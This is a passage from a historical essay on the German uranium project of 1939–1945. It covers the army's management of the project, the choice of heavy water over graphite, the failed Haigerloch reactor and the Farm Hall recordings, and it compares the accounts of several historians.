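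Kant reports that the chemist Kurt Starke looked for element 94 at the Paris cyclotron in 1943 and 1944, without success. Popp and de Klerk therefore exaggerate when they say that German scientists did not even try to study the element.

### Reserved status and the call-ups of 1941

Heisenberg and Weizsäcker lost interest in reactor theory once they believed they had solved its main problems. They left most of it to Müller and Karl-Heinz Höcker, the two students of Weizsäcker whom the army called up in 1941.

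Members of the Uranium Club had reserved status, which was supposed to exempt them from military service. It kept the leading scientists in their laboratories and gave younger men a strong reason to join. Kant suggests that it also affected the content of the research. He writes that most of the senior scientists avoided defining the project too strictly, partly because they were using it to keep young colleagues away from the front. A loose definition let them claim that more people were indispensable, but it also gave the army a less definite programme to direct.

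Protection from the draft failed in 1941, when the armed forces called up ten of the younger employees at the Berlin physics institute, including almost all the doctoral students who worked directly on uranium. The army had requisitioned the institute for war research, but the Army Ordnance Office could not keep these men there. Popp and de Klerk infer that the military did not value the project highly. Höcker, unlike Müller, was lucky enough to return to Berlin, where he spent the rest of the war analysing the reactor experiments and became one of the project's most important members.

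As the war in the east went badly, even senior scientists risked being called up. Their exemptions could depend on personal connections, which were a weak basis for long-term research. After the army began to reconsider the project that winter, the military called up Harteck and Weizsäcker. Walker describes how Heisenberg and the Leipzig chemist Karl-Friedrich Bonhoeffer had to use their connections with senior officers to get the orders cancelled.

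### Free choice of method

The army interfered little with the way scientists worked. Willibald Jentschke, a member of the Vienna group, recalled that the group could choose its own projects as long as it measured nuclear data. Researchers across Germany worked in parallel on six methods of separating uranium isotopes. Harteck and his colleague Wilhelm Groth spent a year and a half on one of them, a tube meant to separate the isotopes in a uranium gas using a temperature difference. They abandoned it in the spring of 1941 and turned to centrifuges.

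Reactor design was equally varied. Wirtz stacked uranium and moderator in flat layers in Berlin, Döpel arranged them in concentric spheres in Leipzig, and Diebner's group began its own series at Gottow, the army's test site, in the summer of 1941. These models were built to measure nuclear constants and find out which arrangement lost the fewest neutrons, and nobody expected them to sustain a chain reaction. Heisenberg kept to layers for a long time because they were easy to calculate. Diebner later hung cubes of uranium on chains, an arrangement that proved better.

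Decentralised organisation was a reasonable way to begin in a young field. Kant thinks it may have been good for science but was not efficient enough for solving a technical problem. He says Harteck was apparently the only member of the Uranium Club who recognised what such a project would require from industry.

The limits on this freedom came largely from other scientists. Walker writes that when Bothe and Harteck each proposed their own reactor experiments, Heisenberg used his prestige and institutional connections to get priority for his. The army had given him no formal power to do this, but it depended on his judgement, and every reactor experiment needed uranium, which was scarce.

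Uranium was scarce inside the project, although the American Institute of Physics notes that Germany's conquests had given it the world's richest supplies of uranium and heavy water. When German troops invaded Belgium in May 1940, the mining company Union Minière held concentrates there containing 844 tonnes of uranium oxide. Germany took 370 tonnes of that during the war, and according to Popp and de Klerk the Uranium Club received none of it. The club's uranium came from Czech mines, which produced about 10 tonnes a year. Auer refined 30 tonnes of oxide during the war, and the chemical firm Degussa turned enough of it into metal to give the researchers 5 tonnes.

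These figures do not quite show that the army kept a plentiful material from its own scientists, because a reactor needs very pure uranium, preferably as metal. Kant points out that Auer's process for making it was still in its early stages. The Belgian concentrate could not be used directly in experiments that required refined metal, although one experiment did not require it.

### Harteck's dry ice

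In the spring of 1940 Harteck thought of a quick and cheap test that would use frozen carbon dioxide, or dry ice, as the moderator. Carbon and oxygen absorb few neutrons, and the cold would also help. At low energies, halving a neutron's speed doubles its chance of splitting a uranium-235 nucleus. A cold moderator slows neutrons more than one at room temperature, so a smaller assembly might be enough. Dry ice would be useless in a reactor meant to produce heat, but Harteck only wanted to demonstrate the reaction.

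His contacts in the chemical industry lent him 15 tonnes of it, so the moderator cost nothing. He then urged Diebner and Heisenberg to lend him all the uranium they could find. They were reluctant, and he received 185 kilograms. (Popp and de Klerk take this figure from a 1967 book by David Irving, who later became a Holocaust denier.) The experiment showed no neutron multiplication, meaning the assembly gave out no more neutrons than its neutron source put in.

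A recent calculation for Popp and de Klerk suggests that, with 15 tonnes of dry ice, Harteck would have needed 12 to 15 tonnes of uranium oxide for a self-sustaining reaction, or up to 20 in a less favourable arrangement. He had between 1 and 1.5 per cent of that.

Accounts differ on whether Harteck could have had more uranium oxide. Kant writes that he received all that was available at the time. Wirtz, who was there, remembered relatively large stocks and found it hard to understand why Harteck did not get them. He added that less pure uranium could have made up the difference, and purity mattered less here because impurities in the uranium do not absorb neutrons as some traces in a moderator do. Heisenberg said after the war that he had opposed a big experiment with "twenty tons of dirty uranium oxide" because Harteck wanted to do the whole project at once.

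The production figures make a full-scale test in spring 1940 unlikely. Ten tonnes of uranium correspond to about 12 tonnes of oxide, so Harteck needed between one and nearly two years' output of the Czech mines, and Germany was only just acquiring the Belgian stocks. But Harteck could have learned something without a self-sustaining reaction. Wirtz believed that with a larger share of the uranium, Harteck would most probably have shown neutron multiplication, which would have changed the course of the project. The shortage also cannot explain why nobody repeated the experiment later, when there was more uranium and a repeat would still have cost almost nothing. Diebner persuaded Harteck to work on enrichment instead.

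Wirtz thought it possible that Diebner wanted to keep such experiments for his own group. Popp and de Klerk doubt that a civil servant of Diebner's rank could have acted so independently, and conclude that the army did not want the test to succeed. Their theory is part of the wider argument over whether anyone held back. A simpler explanation is that Harteck had to ask two men with their own reactor programmes for uranium, and that nobody above them understood the physics well enough, or cared enough, to overrule them.

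### Heavy water or graphite

The choice of moderator had larger consequences because every later reactor experiment depended on it. In the popular account, Bothe's measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons was too high, and this mistake led the army to abandon a material that would have worked. The Americans used graphite in the first self-sustaining reactor in December 1942. The account began among Heisenberg's circle in 1945, while the British were holding them at Farm Hall, a country house, and Heisenberg repeated it in print.

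According to Walker, the army learned that Bothe's result was probably wrong. Wilhelm Hanle, one of the two Göttingen physicists who had alerted the Education Ministry in 1939, doubted the result and ran his own measurements, which showed that Bothe had not allowed enough for impurities in his samples. Ordinary industrial graphite can contain traces of elements that absorb neutrons very strongly, and an experimenter who overlooks them will attribute their effect to the carbon. Hanle sent his findings directly to the Army Ordnance Office, which concluded that he was probably right and that very pure graphite would probably work, but that purifying it would cost too much.

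Heavy water looked cheaper than graphite. When Germany occupied Norway in April 1940, it gained control of the Norsk Hydro works, the only producer of heavy water before the war. Heisenberg had estimated that a reactor would need about five tonnes, and in theory the plant could supply more than that at little cost. He had also calculated that a graphite reactor would need far more material. The American one took 360 tonnes of graphite and 50 tonnes of uranium. According to Walker, the army chose the option that seemed less expensive given the information it had.

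Popp and de Klerk find the explanation for rejecting graphite unsatisfactory. They point out that no document records the decision and that the army's survey of February 1942 justifies it poorly. The survey calls carbon unsuitable and says that purifying it further was practically impossible. But in 1947 the electrical firm Siemens wrote to Heisenberg that purer graphite would have been no problem, and that the existing quality had been good enough for every use so far. Popp and de Klerk also cite a 1980 analysis by the reactor expert Lothar Koester, who found that even with Bothe's high value the physicists could have used graphite if they had taken more of it.

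Both sides rely on the same pages of the army's survey. The sentence Popp and de Klerk quote from it mentions impossibility but not price, so Walker's explanation is less certain than it sounds, although an official might well call something practically impossible when he meant it was too expensive. The letter from Siemens raises the more awkward question of whether anyone had asked the manufacturer. Perhaps nobody had, if the firm had never had a customer who needed purer graphite.

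Bothe deserves less blame than the legend suggests. Kant reports that some of Bothe's former students repeated the measurement in 1980 and found it correct, and he blames Heisenberg for paying too little attention to Bothe's own analysis of the errors. This need not contradict Hanle, because Bothe may have measured his graphite accurately but been wrong to think that better graphite would behave the same way.

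The dates are also evidence against the idea that a single measurement decided the army's choice of heavy water. Diebner, Heisenberg, Wirtz and Bonhoeffer met to discuss the supply of heavy water on 4 January 1940, before Germany invaded Norway. That August, Döpel showed in Leipzig that heavy water was an excellent moderator. Popp and de Klerk place the army's decision shortly after Harteck's failure, while Kant dates Bothe's measurement, which people usually blame, to 1941. If both are right, Bothe's result confirmed the army's existing preference.

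The secrecy rules may explain the survival of the legend that Bothe's mistake led Germany to reject graphite. Hanle reported to the army, and the army decided what to pass on. If nobody told Heisenberg's group that the Army Ordnance Office had received a correction and rejected graphite for other reasons, they could have gone on believing the legend after the war.

The choice of heavy water was defensible in 1940, but it left the project waiting for supplies from a single foreign factory. The physicists had to begin with poor substitutes, paraffin in Berlin and ordinary water in Leipzig, which could not sustain a chain reaction. Popp and de Klerk estimate the delay at two years. Even the Leipzig experiment of spring 1942 used only about 150 litres of heavy water, roughly a thirtieth of the five tonnes Heisenberg thought a reactor would need.

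Heisenberg wrote in a memorandum of 27 November 1941 that nobody could doubt any longer that a reactor would work, but that it required 5 to 10 tonnes of heavy water and as much uranium metal in suitable castings. The Norwegian plant could not produce enough heavy water, and Germany could not expect large-scale production of its own in 1942 without considerably more workers. Heisenberg thought he could carry out the experiment within about two months of receiving the metal, but he did not say when it would arrive.

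## Why did the army give the project up in 1942, and what followed?

The army gave up the uranium project because nobody could promise it a weapon soon enough. On 5 December 1941, eight days after Heisenberg's memorandum, Erich Schumann warned the directors of the institutes involved in a letter that they could justify the work only if they were certain of "attaining an application in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Reed, 2020, *Piles of piles*).

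The German advance had stalled outside Moscow, the economy was under strain, and Hitler had ordered faster arms production. According to Popp and de Klerk, the Army Ordnance Office now had to concentrate on projects that would yield results within about nine months. The rule covered all its weapons research, and Schumann was applying it to uranium. Walker notes that the army had never before asked the scientists for a timetable, but now wanted to know when the new weapons would be ready and whether they could help decide the war.

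The directors met on 16 December. Heisenberg had already made it fairly clear in a memorandum that, with so little heavy water, even an experimental reactor would probably miss the deadline, and a bomb was several steps further off.

Schumann proposed handing coordination of the project back to the Reich Research Council, and General Leeb, the head of the Army Ordnance Office, readily agreed. Leeb wrote after the war that his office had not expected anyone to use an atomic bomb during the war with the research resources available. According to Walker, the army thought the same of its enemies and concluded that neither side could win the war with nuclear weapons. The army would have found it much harder to let the project go if it had believed that the Americans might finish a bomb in time.

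### Selling uranium to a new patron

The army held its last large conference on uranium from 26 to 28 February 1942 and issued a survey for it, *Energy from Uranium*, which Diebner compiled with other scientists. The survey described an explosive "of the highest effectiveness" and assessed the two known routes to one. Separating the isotopes was certainly possible in principle but technically very difficult. The other route was to use element 94, but nobody could test it until a reactor was running, and nobody knew how much of it a reactor would produce.

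Bringing together a sufficient quantity of the explosive, "presumably about 10–100 kg", would be enough to set it off. That is the right order of magnitude, but Popp and de Klerk point out that the short chapter on explosives cites no secret report for any of its claims. They also find that its authors had not yet recognised that a bomb needs fast neutrons.

The survey also contained a plan to build a first self-sustaining reactor, purely as an experiment, as soon as there was enough uranium metal and heavy water. The scientists would then develop it into a practical machine, adapt it to drive ships, submarines, aircraft and vehicles, and produce an explosive. Popp and de Klerk think Diebner probably wrote the introduction, and they complain that historians have read only that part, which raised hopes that the technical chapters did not support. Diebner had good reason to sound optimistic,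 because the project needed a new patron.

The project's physicists would lose their exemption from military service if nobody thought their work important. On 26 February 1942, Heisenberg addressed an audience from politics and industry at the Reich Research Council. He compared the neutrons in uranium to a population in which fission was marriage and capture was death. In ordinary uranium, deaths far outnumber births, so the population dies out. In pure uranium-235, hardly any neutrons would be captured, and a large enough quantity would release its energy in a fraction of a second. He called it an explosive of "quite unimaginable effect" and added that a working reactor would probably produce another explosive, element 94 (plutonium). After the war, Heisenberg said he had pitched the lecture at the level of a Reich minister of the time.

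By January, before the conference, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society was already looking for a director to replace Diebner at the physics institute. Some favoured Walther Bothe, who had more experience of directing experiments, but Otto Hahn and Max von Laue objected that he was difficult to work with, and Paul Harteck insisted on Heisenberg. The army returned the institute to the Society in June. Heisenberg's appointment took effect on 1 October, and three weeks later the party chancellery replied to the Education Ministry that it had no objection. His title was director "at" the institute, because Peter Debye was formally still its director. Heisenberg saw the appointment as the restoration of his honour, and in February 1943 he thanked Himmler for it.

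The army withdrew gradually. Diebner moved to Gottow and continued his reactor experiments there with army money. The army ended its involvement completely only in March 1943, and even then it stipulated that the Reich Research Council keep funding Diebner's group.

### The meeting with Speer

Meanwhile, other officers had become interested in an atomic bomb. Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who was in charge of aircraft production, helped arrange a meeting between the scientists and Albert Speer, the new armaments minister. Leeb, Hahn, Harteck and Diebner also attended. Reed dates the meeting to 6 June 1942, but Heisenberg's text for it, which Soviet forces took from Berlin at the end of the war, is dated 4 June.

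Heisenberg spoke more cautiously about explosives than he had in February, and more urgently about the Americans. He reported that a small assembly in Leipzig, with about 150 litres of heavy water and 600 kilograms of uranium metal, had multiplied the neutrons fed into it, and that an assembly three to six times as wide would be a working reactor. He said it did not seem impossible that a reactor might "one day" lead to explosives a million times more powerful than any known. How long this took would depend particularly on heavy water. He warned that if the war with America lasted several more years, nuclear energy might suddenly decide it.

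His estimate of the size was less precise than it sounded, because the volume of an assembly grows with the cube of its width. An assembly three times as wide needs 27 times the material, and one six times as wide needs 216 times as much. The heavy water needed was therefore between about 4.5 and 36 tonnes. Heisenberg and Robert Döpel, who ran the Leipzig experiment, estimated about five tonnes of heavy water, near the bottom of that range, and ten tonnes of solid uranium metal.

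According to Reed, Heisenberg also told the meeting that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. The passages of the lecture that Walker prints do not include this statement, so Heisenberg may have made it in the discussion.

Speer offered to use all his powers to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones or larger. Heisenberg declined, saying that Germans lacked experience with such machines. Popp and de Klerk call this answer nonsensical, since Bothe was building a cyclotron and Wolfgang Gentner had worked with them in California and Paris. Their account relies on Speer's memoirs, published in 1969. At the time, Speer approved construction work, including a bunker at the physics institute for a large reactor. He concluded that no atomic bomb would be ready during the war, and Milch later remembered the scientists' presentation as unconvincing.

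Hitler's general instruction on armaments put pressure on the army, Schumann proposed giving up the project, Leeb agreed, and Speer decided six months later not to expand it. People often mistake these steps for a single decision by Hitler not to build the bomb. None of the four men ordered the reactor research to stop. Speer's decision mattered most for a bomb, because he was the one with the power to enlarge the project. He made it after hearing Heisenberg describe a bomb as a distant possibility.

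On 23 June, less than three weeks after the lecture, the Leipzig assembly blew up. It was hanging in a tank of water, and hydrogen released from the water exploded. Heisenberg and Döpel barely escaped and lost their uranium and heavy water. This was the last reactor experiment in Leipzig.

### Cubes against plates

Hermann Göring now took over the Reich Research Council from the Education Ministry and made Abraham Esau his plenipotentiary for nuclear physics. Esau regained the project that the army had taken from him in 1939, but he had little authority over it. In February 1943 Albert Vögler, an industrialist favoured by Speer and president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, told Esau that he would divide the research between Berlin and Gottow himself. Esau was also afraid of promising too much. In a story that Popp and de Klerk take from David Irving's book, he warned the scientists that if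 they talked about a bomb, they might spend two years behind barbed wire and would be lost if they still had no bomb by then.

The research was only loosely civilian. By early 1944 nearly the whole physics institute was doing work classed as important to the war, and its low-temperature department was designing equipment for SS troops at the front. But once the army had left the project, nobody had clear authority over both reactor groups, which competed for the same materials.

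Diebner worked out in 1942 that uranium should be spread through the moderator in separate lumps. At Gottow that summer, his group spooned about 25 tonnes of uranium oxide into 6,802 cube-shaped holes in blocks of paraffin. As in earlier tests with paraffin, the neutrons did not increase. His group used more oxide than even Popp and de Klerk's highest estimate of what Harteck's dry-ice experiment had needed in 1940, yet put it in a moderator that the Berlin group had already found inadequate.

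His next experiments used cubes of uranium metal five centimetres across. He first froze 108 of them into heavy ice and then hung 240 on thin wires in liquid heavy water. The second assembly emitted 6 per cent more neutrons than its source supplied, the best result so far. Karl-Heinz Höcker, who evaluated the Gottow experiments, concluded that the lattice of cubes worked considerably better than layers and that cylinders would be better still. Esau agreed, and in August 1943 Höcker cautiously suggested cylinders to Heisenberg.

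Heisenberg kept to his plate design, but the Auer Company had great difficulty making the large castings he had ordered. This delayed the Berlin experiments, while Diebner improvised with the materials he had. Esau even transferred the Berlin institute's heavy water to Gottow. Heisenberg and Vögler then persuaded Speer that Esau had to be removed.

Walther Gerlach, an experimental physicist from Munich, replaced him on 1 January 1944. Gerlach had accepted the post on condition that he alone would distribute the money, so he could have merged the two groups. Instead, he supported both and let them work separately almost until the end of the war.

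Speer's bunker was ready by the spring of 1944, with air-conditioning, portholes for watching the reactor and workshops for uranium and heavy water. Reed gives the materials for the main experiments with heavy water after the Leipzig accident:

| Experiment | Uranium metal | Heavy water | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottow II | about 230 kg | about 200 kg, frozen | 108 cubes |
| Gottow III | about 560 kg | about 590 kg | 240 cubes |
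| Berlin VI, 1944 | 900–2,100 kg | about 1,500 kg | plates |
| Berlin VII, late 1944 | about 1,250 kg | about 1,500 kg | plates, with a graphite jacket |
| Berlin VIII, Haigerloch, 1945 | about 1,500 kg | about 1,500 kg | 664 cubes, with a graphite jacket |

Walker writes that the plates in Berlin did not match the Gottow results, but Heisenberg told Vögler in April 1944 that the multiplication was higher than in any earlier experiment. Both could be right if Walker means the design. The Berlin assembly held about two and a half times as much heavy water as Diebner's best and should have lost fewer neutrons through its surface, so it could have reached a higher multiplication even with a worse design. In the same letter Heisenberg admitted that, judging by the Gottow experiments, a different arrangement of the metal would improve the result.

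Vögler replied by asking whether the work had brought them any closer to "so-called energy bombs". No answer from Heisenberg survives. He had already left the subject of explosives out of a lecture to the academy for aeronautical research in May 1943, when people in Germany were seriously looking for a miracle weapon.

### Heavy water and the move south

The Norwegian plant never delivered as much heavy water as the Germans expected. Norsk Hydro put its main business, nitrogen for fertiliser and explosives, ahead of heavy water, and Allied commandos and bombers repeatedly interrupted production. By 1944 the Berlin group had about 1.5 tonnes, but Heisenberg thought a reactor would need five. The first American heavy-water reactor, which started up that May, could hold about 6.3 tonnes.

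Popp and de Klerk blame the Germans for worsening the shortage by dividing the heavy water among separate groups. Karl Wirtz, who built the Berlin assemblies, later wrote that all the country's uranium and heavy water, combined in one larger experiment, would have been enough for a self-sustaining reaction.

Bombing also drove scientists out of Berlin. About a third of the physics institute moved to Hechingen, in the far south of Germany, in the summer of 1943. Diebner's group went to Stadtilm, in the centre of the country, a year later. Gerlach chose a wine cellar cut into the rock at Haigerloch, near Hechingen, for the reactor. The cellar took months to enlarge, and Wirtz meanwhile prepared another large experiment in the Berlin bunker.

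On 30 January 1945 Gerlach ordered the Berlin group to leave. Its uranium and heavy water went first to Diebner's laboratory at Stadtilm. Heisenberg pressed Gerlach to send them on to Haigerloch, and most of a month passed before Wirtz's team could begin rebuilding the assembly there. The team did not know that the Americans had operated a reactor in 1942. According to *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (Koeth and Hiebert, 2019), they expected Germany to lose the war and hoped to save the reputation of German physics by being first to achieve a self-sustaining reaction.

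### The last experiment at Haigerloch

Heisenberg and Wirtz had finally accepted Höcker's advice and planned to use cylinders, but there was no time to make them, so Wirtz copied Diebner's cubes. He hung 664 of them on 78 wires inside a metal tank with graphite around it, lowered a neutron source through a chimney in the lid and pumped in the heavy water while measuring the neutrons. The only safeguard against a runaway reaction was a block of cadmium, a strong absorber of neutrons, to throw into the tank. The neutron count rose, but when the tank was full the reaction still could not sustain itself.

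In 2009, Grasso and other Italian nuclear engineers modelled the assembly with software for designing modern reactors. Reed reports that they tried three sets of assumptions about the materials and got a *k* of about 0.85 each time, below the 1 that a self-sustaining reaction requires. At that value, each neutron from the source leads on average to 0.85 neutrons in the next generation, 0.85² in the one after, and so on. The sum 1 + *k* + *k*² + … equals 1/(1 − *k*), so the assembly would have multiplied the source's neutrons about 6.7 times. As *k* approaches 1, the sum grows without limit.

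The main fault was that the uranium cubes were too close together. A neutron has to travel about 11 centimetres through heavy water to slow down fully, but the gaps between cubes were only 5 to 8 centimetres, so too many neutrons re-entered the uranium before they had slowed down enough.

The usual estimate is that the assembly needed to be 50 per cent larger. Koeth and Hiebert take this to mean 50 per cent more cubes, or 996. Koeth found papers in the American National Archives on about 400 more cubes of the same size, which had belonged to Diebner's group. Together the two stocks came to about 1,064 cubes. Koeth and Hiebert write that this would have been more than enough for a self-sustaining reaction, though in their conclusion they claim only that pooling the cubes would have brought the Germans "significantly closer" to one.

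The more modest claim is easier to defend, because a larger assembly needed more heavy water as well as more cubes. An assembly with 50 per cent more of everything would have needed 2.25 tonnes of heavy water, and Wirtz had 1.5. If he had hung Diebner's cubes in the existing tank, the cubes would have been even closer together, and they were already too close. Diebner had used 590 kilograms at Gottow, but that may have been part of Wirtz's 1.5 tonnes, since the groups had passed heavy water back and forth.

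It is also doubtful that 50 per cent more material would have been enough. In the simplest reactor theory, *k* = *k*∞/(1 + *L*), where *k*∞ is the value for an assembly so large that no neutrons escape. *L* measures the escape and is inversely proportional to the square of the assembly's width. Adding 50 per cent more material makes an assembly only about 14 per cent wider, which cuts *L* by about a quarter. For this to raise *k* from 0.85 to 1, *k*∞ would have to be about 2.3, which is impossible with natural uranium because each neutron it absorbs produces only about 1.3 new ones.

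The figures do agree if "50 per cent larger" meant 50 per cent wider in every direction, which gives a plausible *k*∞ of 1.16. But that reactor would have needed 3.4 times the material, or about 2,240 cubes and five tonnes of heavy water, the quantity Heisenberg had estimated in the first winter of the war. This theory is crude, and better spacing would have reduced the amount needed. Still, it suggests that even with Diebner's cubes, Wirtz would have been well short unless he had also found more heavy water and redesigned the lattice.

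On 30 October 1944 Gerlach wrote to Heisenberg to propose a large experiment "with all the cubes" as soon as possible, without waiting for the cylinders. He said the authorities supervising research were pressing him for results, and conceded that they had a point, since so many men were exempt from military service to do such experiments. The letter seems to contradict Popp and de Klerk's claim that nobody in Germany ever discussed a joint experiment, though Gerlach may have meant only the Berlin group's cubes. Either way, the Berlin materials were in Diebner's laboratory three months later. If Diebner's own cubes were there too, the two stocks were briefly in the same place before Heisenberg had his share sent south.

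American troops captured Haigerloch on 23 April 1945. The scientists had already taken the assembly apart, buried the cubes in a field and hidden the heavy water in petrol cans in a mill. The Allies dug up 659 of the 664 cubes.

What Diebner's group did in its last months is less certain. Walker, drawing on the historian Rainer Karlsch's book *Hitlers Bombe* (2005), writes that the group's final reactor experiment may have worked briefly before ending in an accident. He also accepts that some of Diebner's scientists built and tested a device that used shaped explosive charges to try to set off fission and fusion in small samples, though he says nobody has established whether the device produced any nuclear reaction. Popp and de Klerk deny that anyone in Germany worked on a nuclear weapon.

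A physical test might help with the reactor claim. Koeth and Hiebert tested a cube from Haigerloch for caesium-137, a radioactive fission product, and found none, which confirmed that the cube had never been in a self-sustaining reactor. The same test on cubes from Diebner's last experiment could show whether they had been in one, if the reaction lasted long enough to leave a detectable trace.

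## Was state control the reason Germany built neither a reactor nor a bomb?

State control was one cause among several, and it hindered the reactor more than the bomb. Even the reactor project often suffered from too little control, because the authorities let separate groups compete for uranium and heavy water and never made them pool their supplies. A bomb would also have needed a whole industry, which Germany never began to build, for reasons historians have debated since 1947.

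The oldest explanation is that dictatorship ruined German science. Samuel Goudsmit, an American physicist, was scientific head of the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies to look for a German atomic bomb. In his book *Alsos* (1947) he argued that the regime had driven out good physicists, put politics before science and given authority to incompetent men. He also argued that the physicists who remained were too sure of their superiority to notice they had fallen behind. There is evidence for each part of this argument. Popp and de Klerk write that a quarter of all German physics professors had to leave in 1933.

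Goudsmit's explanation, however, would also predict failure in other fields where the same dictatorship developed formidable weapons. The party's campaign against theoretical physics had largely failed by the time the uranium project needed theorists. Popp and de Klerk add that the project never required more than the remaining scientists were able to do. Physicists who had fled to America knew those scientists well and feared them. One of the émigrés, Eugene Wigner, warned that the Germans could have six plutonium bombs before the end of 1942.

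### A judgement about time and money

Walker's explanation fits the documents better. According to his *Introduction* (2024) to *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Germany did not need powerful new weapons while it was winning quick victories, so uranium research had low priority and made modest progress. The army reviewed the research in the winter of 1941–42 and concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The research continued because the Americans, who had far greater resources, seemed to be doing it too. In his earlier study of the physics institute, Walker calls the officials' decision reasonable and denies that they were naive or short-sighted.

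In a review of Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Reed (2025) notes that the United States made the opposite decision in the same months. American officials expanded their programme because they thought a bomb might be decisive in a long war. Both governments were considering a weapon that was years away, but the German army wanted results within months.

The spending figures show how far the two programmes then diverged. All conversions in the table use Popp and de Klerk's rate of five Reichsmarks to the dollar.

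| Programme | Reichsmarks | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| German uranium project, 1939–1945 | 10 million | 2 million |
| German rocket programme | 2 billion | 400 million |
| Manhattan Project | 10 billion | 2 billion |

Wartime currency conversions are imprecise, but no plausible exchange rate would close a gap of a thousand to one. Germany spent 200 times as much on rockets as on uranium. This comparison is more informative, because it shows that Germany could pay for an ambitious new weapon when its leaders wanted one. Even so, the rocket programme cost only a fifth as much as the Manhattan Project.

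Popp and de Klerk agree that Germany could not have copied the American uranium bomb, which took two thirds of the Manhattan Project's budget, but they think plutonium was affordable. The American reactors and chemical plants at Hanford cost 600 million dollars and could produce material for 36 bombs a year. After adding the cost of the design laboratory at Los Alamos, they estimate about 20 million dollars, or 100 million Reichsmarks, for the first bombs, which is a twentieth of Germany's rocket budget. They do not rule out that Germany, with an early start and a larger staff, would have had a few plutonium bombs before the war ended.

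This estimate is too low. Dividing 600 million dollars by 36 gives about 17 million per bomb, the average cost in a year when the whole plant is running. But a plant has to be built before it can produce even one bomb. A plant a tenth of the size would cost more than a tenth as much and require almost as much design work. Still, even several times that estimate would have been less than Germany spent on rockets, so cost alone does not explain why nobody tried.

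According to Popp and de Klerk, the scientists did not demand better funding, staff or equipment in their reports to the army. The small budget therefore resulted mostly from the judgement that a bomb would come too late, although it then made that outcome more certain.

### What the rocket programme says about army control

The Army Ordnance Office also ran the rocket programme that produced the V-2, the ballistic missile Germany fired at London and Antwerp from September 1944. The office worked with leading scientists on explosives, ballistics and hollow charges, and its head, General Leeb, singled out the hollow charges as a success of his research department. Popp and de Klerk describe this research as well managed and aimed at concrete goals that could be reached soon.

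It is hard to blame the German failure on army control itself. The same office, under the same dictatorship and wartime secrecy, still developed a difficult new weapon, the rocket. Unlike the rocket engineers, the uranium project had no definite weapon to build and no large central works, and Popp and de Klerk found that no graduate engineers took part in it. Moving the project to the Reich Research Council in 1942 did not provide any of these.

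The success of the V-2 does not prove that the army would have built a bomb with the same money. The army had been developing rockets since the early 1930s, and its engineers could launch one, watch it fail and build a better one. Nobody could test a nuclear explosive on a small scale, and until 1942 the physicists had not seen an assembly multiply neutrons. The V-2 was also only a technical success, since it did not change the course of the war.

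Scientists could also keep considerable influence under formal control. In a 1968 interview that Popp and de Klerk quote, Heisenberg said that he, Weizsäcker and Wirtz had thought it very important that the work "must remain in our hands", and that they had achieved this. He was speaking more than twenty years after the war, but the army's dependence on his advice partly supports his claim.

### The recordings at Farm Hall

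In the summer of 1945 the British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded them with hidden microphones. All but Max von Laue had worked on uranium. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker follows their conversations before and after they learned about Hiroshima.

Before the news, Heisenberg thought he had something to offer the Allies. In June he told the British officer in charge of the group that the captured documents did not show how far the German experiments had advanced. He asked to meet British and American scientists to tell them about the latest theories.

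On 6 August Otto Hahn was the first of the scientists to hear that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. He felt personally responsible for the deaths because he had discovered fission. Heisenberg did not believe the report and suggested that "some dilettante in America" was behind it. The nine o'clock news confirmed the report, and the scientists began to discuss whether they could have done the same.

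Harteck thought they might have succeeded if the highest authorities had been willing to sacrifice everything. Heisenberg said they would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men just to build the thing. Weizsäcker said that even with full support they might not have got as far as the Americans, and that American bombers would have destroyed the German factories. All three remarks fit Walker's explanation, and the men made them before historians had divided on the subject.

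The conversation then turned to whether they had wanted a bomb. Weizsäcker said the physicists had not wanted to build one "on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Hahn replied at once that he did not believe it, though he was thankful they had failed. Bagge told Diebner that the claim was absurd, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Heisenberg said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb. Later he told Hahn that they had not wanted Hitler to win. In a letter to his son, Laue gave both the lack of resources and the unwillingness as reasons they had not built a bomb.

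The recordings are good evidence of what the scientists knew and expected in August 1945. Their astonishment was real and shows that they did not think they were losing a race. But it does not show that they had been trying to build a bomb, since they could have believed they led the world in reactors while avoiding one. The claim that they had held back on principle was disputed the evening it was first made. Hahn and Bagge knew of no wartime agreement among the scientists to do so.

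The conversations are less reliable evidence of the men's private motives in 1940 or 1942. They were talking in front of colleagues, in captivity, about an event that had shaken them, and they had reasons both to claim and to deny that they had refused on moral grounds. A moral refusal would impress the Allies, but Gerlach warned that people in Germany would regard them as saboteurs and that they would not stay alive there for long. The exact wording is also uncertain, because historians have only the English version of most of the conversations, and the German edition had to translate them back.

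### Did the Germans understand a bomb?

The Farm Hall transcripts are also the main evidence for the view that the Germans failed because their science was wrong. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998) that Heisenberg sympathised with the regime and that arrogance and incompetence kept him from serving it better. After the news of Hiroshima, Heisenberg doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235, as if a bomb required that much. Hahn was puzzled, because Heisenberg had once told him that very little would be enough. About a week later, Heisenberg presented a better but still inaccurate calculation of the critical mass, the smallest amount that can explode.

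Popp and de Klerk conclude that Heisenberg had never calculated the critical mass before. Walker attributes much of the confusion to the vague news reports and to the German scientists' desperate wish to believe that the Americans had not completely outdone them. In his study of the institute, Walker argued that someone in Germany must have calculated the critical mass at least once, though nobody has found the calculation.

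German reactor research was respectable. In November 1945 the Manhattan Project physicists Alvin Weinberg and Lothar Nordheim reviewed it and judged it "in no way inferior to ours", and in some respects superior. Their review covered only reactor physics, not enrichment or a bomb. Walker calls Heisenberg's belief that a reactor would regulate itself dangerous but not incompetent, and notes that the Americans also made mistakes.

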